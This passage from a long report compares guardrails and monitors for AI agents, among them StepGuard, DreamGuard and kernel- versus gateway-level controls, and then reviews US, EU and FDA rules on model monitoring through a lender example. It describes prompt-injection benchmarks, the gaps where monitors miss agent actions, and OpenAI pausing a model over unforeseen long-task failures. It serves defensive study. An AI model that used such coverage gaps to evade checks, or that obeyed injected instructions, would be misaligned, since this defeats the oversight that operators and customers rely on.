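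Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for small corrections to refused calls. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail in the call, Lean found a permitted correction for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction redirected a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search on recorded conversations, so the agents never received the corrections, and it isn't clear how many more tasks the agents would have completed with them.

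### Learned judges

Explicit rules work when software can look up the relevant facts, but deciding whether an email reveals private information takes judgement. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to judge each proposed action, given the user's request, the available tools and the steps so far.

Real unsafe actions are rare, so they used language models to generate training examples in groups of four:

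- a run in which the agent takes an unsafe action
- a run with the same earlier steps in which the agent refuses that action
- a run with the same earlier steps in which the agent finds a safe way to continue
- an ordinary run that uses the same tools

The judge learns from the matched runs to assess the action itself. Without them, it might learn to block whenever a payment tool or suspicious document appears.

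After the first stage of training, the judge recognised 91.1% of unsafe actions but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage gave more weight to whichever group the judge was classifying less accurately, which changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. In live tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, agents completed 90.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 85.3% when the second stage used standard training. The share of successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

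The table compares agents with and without StepGuard. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, harm means the share of attacks that succeed. For AgentHarm, in which users make harmful requests, harm is a score for how fully the agent carries them out.

| Benchmark | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard | Legitimate tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
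| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

Zheng and colleagues' main claim is that, averaged over the first two benchmarks, successful attacks fell by 77.3% and the task completion rate fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, the completion rate fell by 18 points.

The judge was also tested on 100 records of agent runs that people had labelled by hand. It correctly identified 88% of the unsafe runs but wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones (24%). Half of the safe runs contained a failed attack, so the false-alarm rate on a lender's ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

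Each check took 0.6 seconds. With about four checks per task, checking took 2.5 seconds, or 7.24% of the total time. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice, but the delay would be far too long for an automated trading system like Knight Capital's.

### Predicting future risk

An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. The guardrail it describes is designed to predict such harm before the last step.

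DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run, so its checks don't become slower as the run gets longer. For each proposed action, it predicts what the summary will look like afterwards and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action is harmful in itself, and the other whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at the first harmful step. For a limited number of steps before it, the target is

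exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

where d is the number of steps until the harm and ρ controls how quickly the target fades. With ρ = 2, it is 1 for the step just before the harm, 0.61 two steps before and 0.37 three steps before.

At run time, DreamGuard combines the immediate score with two running averages of the longer-term score. The combined score is high if any of the three is high, but several moderate scores also add up. If all three were 0.3 and had full weight, the combined score would be 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate score is above one threshold, and holds it if the combined score is above another.

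The thresholds come from safe runs. To set the second threshold, the operator records the highest combined score in each run. With 99 safe runs and a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these scores. Because only the highest score in each run is used, the target applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains.

The table compares DreamGuard with Llama Guard 4, a text classifier that Lin and colleagues adapted to records of agents' actions.

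| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard | Safe runs flagged, DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught, Llama Guard 4 | Safe runs flagged, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 40.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 42.7% | 1.2% |

In SafetyDrift, risk builds up over several steps, and the text classifier flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. This is good evidence that guards for agents need more than a text classifier. On AgentDojo, however, Llama Guard 4 had a slightly higher F1 score than DreamGuard because it raised far fewer false alarms.

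DreamGuard's result on the SafetyDrift benchmark also needs some caution. Lin and colleagues trained the system and set its thresholds on other runs from the same benchmark. The percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so the test probably contained only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one unsafe run missed and one safe run flagged. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. On the other benchmarks, the same thresholds flagged between 10% and 29% of safe runs. Data drift had affected the guardrail itself, and Lin and colleagues suggest resetting the thresholds with data from the new setting.

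How early DreamGuard intervened also varied. On SafetyDrift, it intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 3.6 steps. On ASSE-Security, where most harm is immediate, it did so in 34.8% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 0.6 steps.

Its main advantage is speed, an average of 25 milliseconds per check. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, its safety rate was 72.9%, and the agent kept 90.4% of its usefulness on legitimate tasks. That safety rate would be too low for a lender to rely on it alone for large payments.

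### What a monitor can enforce in principle

In 2000, long before language models could use tools, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that works by watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair the violation. "Never refund a customer more than €400 in a day" is a safety property, but "Eventually confirm every refund" is not, because the confirmation could always still come.

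In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back and release them later. It could enforce the confirmation rule by holding each refund until the agent writes the confirmation.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) analyses guards that must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. Ray requires such a guard to stop every violation and never interfere with a run that follows the rule. Ray proves that this is possible only if the rule is a safety property and the guard has enough memory to recognise when an action would break it.

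The confirmation rule fails this test. If the guard allows a refund, it can't recover the money when no confirmation follows. If it blocks the refund, it interferes with agents that would have sent the confirmation. The lender could avoid the problem by rewriting the rule as "never send a refund before its confirmation", which is a safety property.

Enforcing a rule such as the daily limit requires remembering a running total for each customer. Ray shows that software can check in advance whether rules with this kind of total are trivial. No program can do this for every rule that uses two counters that can go down as well as up.

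The proof also assumes that the guard has the correct facts. This is reasonable for amounts and dates, but a guard that has to recognise private information in an email will make mistakes. The operator then has to choose between missing more violations and blocking more legitimate actions. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the guard sets a minimum rate of wrongful blocks, and adding another layer that uses the same information can't lower that minimum. Adding information, such as the customer's payment history, might lower it.

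An operator can still get a statistical guarantee by using known violations to set the threshold. Suppose the lender has 99 past violations and blocks every action that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. A new violation of the same kind then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of getting through. With only 50 past violations, the best such guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%, and the lender could guarantee 1% only by blocking every action.

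The 1% limit applies to each action separately, so over a run with 20 violating actions, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 20%. The guarantee also depends on new violations resembling old ones, so it doesn't hold against somebody who deliberately changes their approach.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. The agent may ask the customer for confirmation, try something else or repeat the same call. Ray therefore warns that records of unguarded agents may not show how well a guard will work in use. On τ²-bench, for example, agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions when LeanGuard gave no reason for a refusal, and 719 blocked calls for 526 actions when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. Live tests like those of StepGuard and DreamGuard are therefore more informative than accuracy on recorded actions.

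### How many actions pass through a check

A guard can't stop an action that never reaches it, even if its policy is perfect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 ways an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for where operators put controls, including one with no controls. It also identifies which of the 15 each design checks in every setup.

| Where the control sits | Ways checked, of 15 |
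|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 |
| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 |
| Permission checks in the agent's software | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

Programs reach files and networks through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A control there can cover much more but has less information about each action. It can detect that a program has opened a file, but not which tool or customer request was responsible, so it can't determine whether a refund is justified. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the narrower designs.

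Another test measured coverage by running 15 actions with real products while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A combination of permission checks and a gateway checked seven of the actions, and the other eight took effect without any check. A kernel-level control also checked only seven, because it monitored only some kinds of event. The two setups checked different actions, so using both would have covered 14 of the 15.

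The test used only four of the 15 ways of acting, so most of the table above is based on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control, which may still have made the wrong decision. Still, the measurements give buyers reason not to assume that a product checks everything an agent does, and buyers often have little other evidence. He and Yu cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only four of 30 deployed agent systems came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

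The lender could run a simple version of this test by comparing its guard's log with the bank's payment records. Any refund that appears in the bank's records but not in the log was paid without the guard checking it.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes problems with a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from these failures, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, and gave users more visibility and control.

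It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because when a model works for hours or days, checks on individual actions may not show where the work is heading. The reasoning behind DreamGuard is similar.

In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI had also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks, and was holding back a larger training run while it added new safeguards.

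## Monitoring within operational risk management, 2011 to 2026

OpenAI was able to pause its long-running model because someone there had the authority to do so, and it met a set of conditions before restoring access. A drift alarm likewise achieves little unless the operator has decided in advance who will respond, how quickly, and what that person may do. Banks make these decisions as part of operational risk management, and US supervisors have published general guidance on models since 2011.

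### From an alarm to a decision

The lender first needs an inventory, a list of every model it runs. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued together in April 2026, describes this as common practice. It recommends recording enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. For the lender, the most useful entry may be each model's inputs. If the credit-bureau feed breaks, the lender could see immediately which other models rely on it.

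The next step is to judge each model's materiality, which the guidance defines by exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (such as managing financial risk). The lender's default model is material because half a broken feed costs €500,000 a month. The document-sorting model needs less attention because a misfiled document costs €10. But if the lender later let software read incomes from documents the sorter had filed as payslips and pass them to the default model, a €10 error could become a €5,000 one. The guidance therefore recommends monitoring even immaterial models for conditions that would make them material.

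Each important model then needs an indicator, a threshold, a named owner and a fallback.

| Model | Indicator | Alarm | Owner | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | Applications with no answer from the credit bureau, checked hourly | More than 1% | Head of data engineering | Staff look up applicants by hand |
| Default model | Borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months | More than 116 of one month's borrowers | Head of credit risk | Points table and smaller loans |
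| Document sorter | Errors in 400 checked documents a week | CUSUM above 4 points | Head of operations | Clerks sort the documents |
| Customer assistant | Refunds in the bank's records but not in the guard's log | Any | Head of customer service | Staff answer questions and pay refunds |

Missed payments in the first three months partly indicate the 12-month outcome, well before it is known. Suppose 1% of the 8,840 borrowers the lender approves each month, about 88, normally miss a payment this early. The standard deviation of that count is about 9, so a three-standard-deviation limit is 116. If every applicant's risk doubles and early missed payments double too, the count rises to 177 and triggers the alarm after three months instead of 12. By then the lender has made loans that will produce 600 more defaults than expected, compared with 2,400 if it had waited a year.

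Early missed payments are only a proxy for default. They would not reveal a rise in borrowers who lose their jobs in month eight, and payment suspensions could hide borrowers' financial difficulties, as they may have done in 2020.

Suppose the bureau stops returning data for half of all applications. The alarm goes to the head of data engineering within an hour, and the investigation is short because the error log shows failed requests. Staff can look up the affected applicants by hand for, say, €10 each, while the model goes on scoring the other half. At 5,000 affected applications a month, this fallback would cost €50,000, a tenth of the expected loss from scoring them on faulty data.

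Other alarms take longer to diagnose, and the right response depends on the cause.

| What the investigation finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A fault in the records | Repair it, use the fallback for affected cases, and recheck decisions already made |
| More applicants of a familiar kind, with the same risk as before | Keep the model and record the finding |
| All applicants default more often, in the same order of risk | Recalibrate the model |
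| Some groups default more often and others do not | Redevelop the model, and restrict loans to the affected groups meanwhile |
| No clear cause, but losses are growing | Switch to the fallback, or stop lending |

Recalibration changes a model's probabilities to match recent outcomes without changing how it ranks applicants. If every applicant's risk has doubled, doubling the estimates is enough. A bank that doesn't yet have enough outcomes to recalibrate properly can add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. For example, it might add two percentage points to every predicted risk for three months.

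The owner needs the authority to carry out these responses. Knight Capital had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect its order system, whereas a hospital committee at Michigan was able to pause the sepsis alerts, and did so. But an owner with authority may have reasons not to use it. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on loan volume may prefer to dismiss an alarm as false. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

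Last, the lender reviews the alarm itself and records whether it was right, how long each stage took, and whether to change the threshold. Without these records, the lender can't estimate the quantities it needs to choose a threshold.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a false alarm costs the lender €5,000 to investigate, and an undetected harmful shift costs €40,000 a week, equivalent to eight extra defaults. The lender can choose a sensitive setting or a strict one.

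| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 12 | 1 |
| Detection delay | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Yearly cost of false alarms | €60,000 | €5,000 |
| Cost of the delay, per harmful shift | €80,000 | €320,000 |
| Yearly total with one harmful shift a year | €140,000 | €325,000 |
| Yearly total with one harmful shift in ten years | €68,000 | €37,000 |

The sensitive setting is much cheaper if harmful shifts are common and dearer if they are rare. The two cost the same when the number of harmful shifts a year is

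r = (extra false alarms × cost of each) / (weeks saved × cost per week) = (11 × 5,000) / (6 × 40,000) = 0.23,

or about one every 4.4 years. A more expensive shift lowers the break-even rate. The broken bureau feed costs about €115,000 a week, and at that price the sensitive setting pays for itself if such a fault happens more than once every 12 or 13 years.

The frequency of harmful shifts is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the lender has had one in five years, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 years to just over one a year. That range includes both cases in the table, so the lender can't choose a setting from its own history alone. Wrongly choosing the strict setting is the more expensive mistake, because it wastes €185,000 a year if a harmful shift comes every year, whereas the sensitive setting wastes €55,000 a year if none ever comes.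 A lender that doesn't know how often to expect harmful shifts therefore has some reason to choose the sensitive setting and treat the €55,000 as an insurance premium.

That reasoning assumes that staff investigate every alarm. With one harmful shift a year, the sensitive setting produces 13 alarms, only one of them real, and staff may start to dismiss them. Suppose a dismissed alarm lets the shift run for another eight weeks. If staff dismiss more than about 58% of real alarms, the sensitive setting loses its advantage even at one shift a year.

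The calculation also depends on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm automatically stopped lending and each false stop cost €50,000, then with one shift a year the sensitive threshold would cost €680,000 and the strict one €370,000. The lender could instead use both thresholds, with the sensitive one starting an investigation and only the strict one stopping the model.

While the shift continues, the lender loses money at the same rate after the alarm as before it. A four-week investigation therefore adds €160,000 in losses, twice what the lender lost waiting for the sensitive detector to raise the alarm. Halving the investigation time would save €80,000 per shift with either setting, and may be easier than finding a better detector.

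### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published joint guidance on model risk in April 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The guidance made ongoing monitoring one of three core elements of validation, alongside evaluating the model's design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year. For models with long forecast horizons, it recommended "early warning" measures soon after introduction, such as a lender's count of early missed payments.

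SR 11-7 was guidance, but its legal status was unclear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2019 that it counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review new rules.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the revised guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on models and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The OCC had already told smaller banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

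SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. A good monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems, and a model that no longer performs well may need an overlay, adjustment or redevelopment. How often a bank monitors depends on the model, its materiality and the available data. Banks should also monitor models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance mentions performance thresholds but leaves each bank to set its own.

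SR 26-2 states that it contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore ignore the recommended inventory without criticism, but supervisors may act if it loses a large sum because nobody knew which models used a broken feed.

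The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the lender were American, it would probably fall well below that threshold. Even if all 8,840 of its monthly loans were for €20,000, it would lend only about €2.1 billion a year.

Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The definition would cover the lender's default model and document sorter, but would exclude many of the lender's guardrails, such as a cap on loan size or a rule that blocks repeated refunds. This seems odd for operational risk, since a cap mistyped as €200,000 instead of €20,000 could cost more than a slightly worse model.

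SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The lender's customer assistant is a generative AI agent, so the guidance does not cover it. For tools it does not cover, the guidance says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve concerns about AI themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* emphasizes that banks must still address the risks.

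The agencies had some reason to wait, because much of SR 26-2 concerns models that turn data into numerical estimates, which a bank can compare with outcomes. That method is poorly suited to checking an assistant's explanation of a repayment fee. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, separately called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance was "fit for the future".

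### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC addressed the excluded systems less than seven months later, on November 4, when Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply that a system exceeds human abilities.

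In the framework, the OCC (2026) says that a bank should identify, measure, monitor and control AI's contribution to the operational, compliance and credit risks it already manages. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the lender's assistant wrongly sent a refund twice, the lender would therefore record an operational loss, as it would if a clerk had made the mistake.

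The framework has 16 components in six groups. Performance monitoring belongs to the oversight group, which covers who watches a system and who is accountable for it. Another group, resilience, covers a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and correct failures while critical business continues. Other components include testing, suppliers, cybersecurity and internal audit.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. The OCC's example is a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. The lender's assistant would likewise become riskier once it could refund fees, even with the same language model.

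The OCC's illustrative scheme sorts AI uses into four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as uses with considerable autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances, and Tier 4 as uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. The factors for assigning a tier include how easily a bank can reverse a decision and whether it can explain one. The scheme has no required scoring formula and no fixed list of controls for each tier, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

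The framework covers several problems that the lender would have with its assistant. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if updates, prompts or suppliers change its behaviour. Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An underwriter with ten seconds to approve each of an agent's decisions would probably lack the practical ability to intervene, despite having the authority.

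A second article in the National Law Review describes how the framework addresses suspending AI systems, keeping records that let a bank reconstruct what they did, and reversing harmful actions. It suggests that banks rehearse their response to such incidents. One useful exercise for the lender would be to revoke the assistant's access to the payment system on a quiet morning, measure how long this takes, and see whether staff can handle the refunds.

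Stopping a faulty system doesn't repair the harm already done. Legal 500's article says that after an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and have somebody independent verify the remedy. Suppose the lender's assistant wrongly told customers for two weeks that early repayment was free. If 600 customers asked about it and 20 complained, the lender would need to examine all 600 conversations, which it could do only if it had kept them.

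Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific supervisory framework from a federal bank regulator, but notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but many probably will because examiners may refer to it when they visit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that examiners are to tailor their reviews to the materiality of each use, so a bank that has already ranked its uses by materiality will find an examination easier.

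### Binding duties in the EU and change plans at the FDA

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, including the lender's default model, as high-risk, and it divides monitoring between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it.

Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide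 turnover, whichever is higher.

This division of duties works well when the lender buys the model, because the provider knows how the model works and the lender knows which borrowers defaulted. A lender that builds a model for its own use has both sets of duties. But the Act relies heavily on existing supervision for banks. A financial institution meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with the internal-governance rules of EU financial law.

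The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. As a result, there is no record yet of how well these duties work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different approach for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change to a device, which makes it slow to retrain a model after drift. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

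1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the criteria it must meet
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks

For example, the manufacturer of a chest X-ray classifier might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of abnormalities and clear at least 85% of healthy patients when tested on 1,000 newly labelled images. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one.

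This settles the response to an alarm in advance, and an outside body has checked the criteria. But the plans are optional, and they cover how to change a model, not how to detect that it needs changing, so a manufacturer can have an approved retraining plan and no good way to tell when to use it. Dolin and colleagues point out that few AI healthcare tools have monitoring plans, which suggests that this gap is real.

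| Document | Who chooses the threshold | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | The bank | None of its own |
| OCC framework | The bank | None of its own |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the provider, through its plan and instructions | Binding, from December 2027 for credit scoring |
| FDA change plan | The manufacturer, with the FDA's approval | Optional to request, binding once authorised |

### Evidence on what organisations do

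Guidance documents describe good practice, and much less evidence exists on actual practice. The report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six kinds of monitoring:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service is reliable
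- how people experience and understand it
- security
- compliance with rules
- large-scale effects on people

The lender's plan covers the first two fairly well but barely addresses the other four. Participants and papers described drift detection as difficult and repeatedly called for more guidance on methods. They hadn't settled how often to monitor or how much to automate. Missing labels make both questions harder, because an organisation without reliable reference answers can't easily measure the effect of a missed week of monitoring or check whether its automatic scores are right.

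This records experts' views, mostly about generative AI. It is good evidence that common methods are lacking, but it doesn't show how many organisations have a threshold, an owner or a fallback.

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues examined published accounts of monitoring in production. They started with 7,186 search results and kept 94 sources, 57 of them from outside academic journals and conferences. They included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had evidence of real deployment. Even so, only 33 of the sources tested an approach or tool. The nine already mentioned did so in live production, and the other 24 did so offline or in controlled conditions. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from informal sources and vendors' own claims.

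No source covered a whole production system, from the incoming data to the business decision. That matters for a fault like the lender's, which starts in a data feed, passes through a model that is working correctly and appears a year later as bad loans. A team that monitors only the model might never trace those loans back to the data feed.

People still do much of the configuration of monitors, including choosing the baseline (the reference sample or normal level) and the acceptable range around it. Naveed and colleagues describe these as decisions that depend on a system's goals and require agreement among engineers, managers and subject experts. The cost example supports this, since no detector can calculate the cost of a week of bad loans from the data alone.

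The review could include only what organisations publish, so it may have missed thorough tests that a large bank, for example, ran on its monitors and kept private. A smaller firm choosing a tool can't use them either, and has little public evidence to go on.

### Should supervisors set the thresholds?

The argument for leaving thresholds to firms is partly statistical. Chance alone can push the population stability index above 0.10 at a small bank, while the lender's broken bureau feed leaves it below that level. A supervisor that required every bank to act at 0.10 would cause needless investigations and still miss serious faults. Firms also differ in how often they face harmful shifts, so a threshold that suits a firm with one every year would be wasteful for a firm with one every decade.

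The argument for outside requirements is that a firm counts only its own losses. Suppose a harmful shift occurs every six years and costs the lender and wrongly refused applicants €40,000 a week each. If the lender counts only its own losses, it should choose the strict setting, which costs it about €58,000 a year, over the sensitive one, which costs it about €73,000. With the applicants' losses included, the strict setting costs about €112,000 a year and the sensitive one about €87,000, so the lender's choice is worse overall even though its arithmetic is correct. A firm may also prefer a detector that rarely raises alarms because each alarm creates a record that somebody knew about a problem.

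These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a supervisor can regulate a monitor's performance without setting a threshold for any particular index. It could require lenders to detect a 20% rise in early missed payments within three months at least 80% of the time, with no more than one false alarm a year. The lender in this example could meet that standard by raising an alarm whenever more than 101 of a month's borrowers miss an early payment. This rule would detect the rise about 96% of the time.

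A lender with a tenth as many borrowers would have too few cases to succeed even half the time, whatever threshold it chose. A uniform standard would therefore have to be loose enough for small firms to meet, or exempt them. Supervisors would also need evidence on detection delays, which the published literature mostly lacks.

For now, it is more defensible to require each firm to choose its own drift threshold, test it on past data with artificial shifts, and show an examiner the resulting false-alarm rate and detection delay. The US market-access rule that Knight Capital broke is already similar, since each broker sets its own capital limit. For a lender's drift alarm, the equivalent of that rule's automatic block would be a named person who must respond by a deadline, and a fallback that takes over if nobody does.
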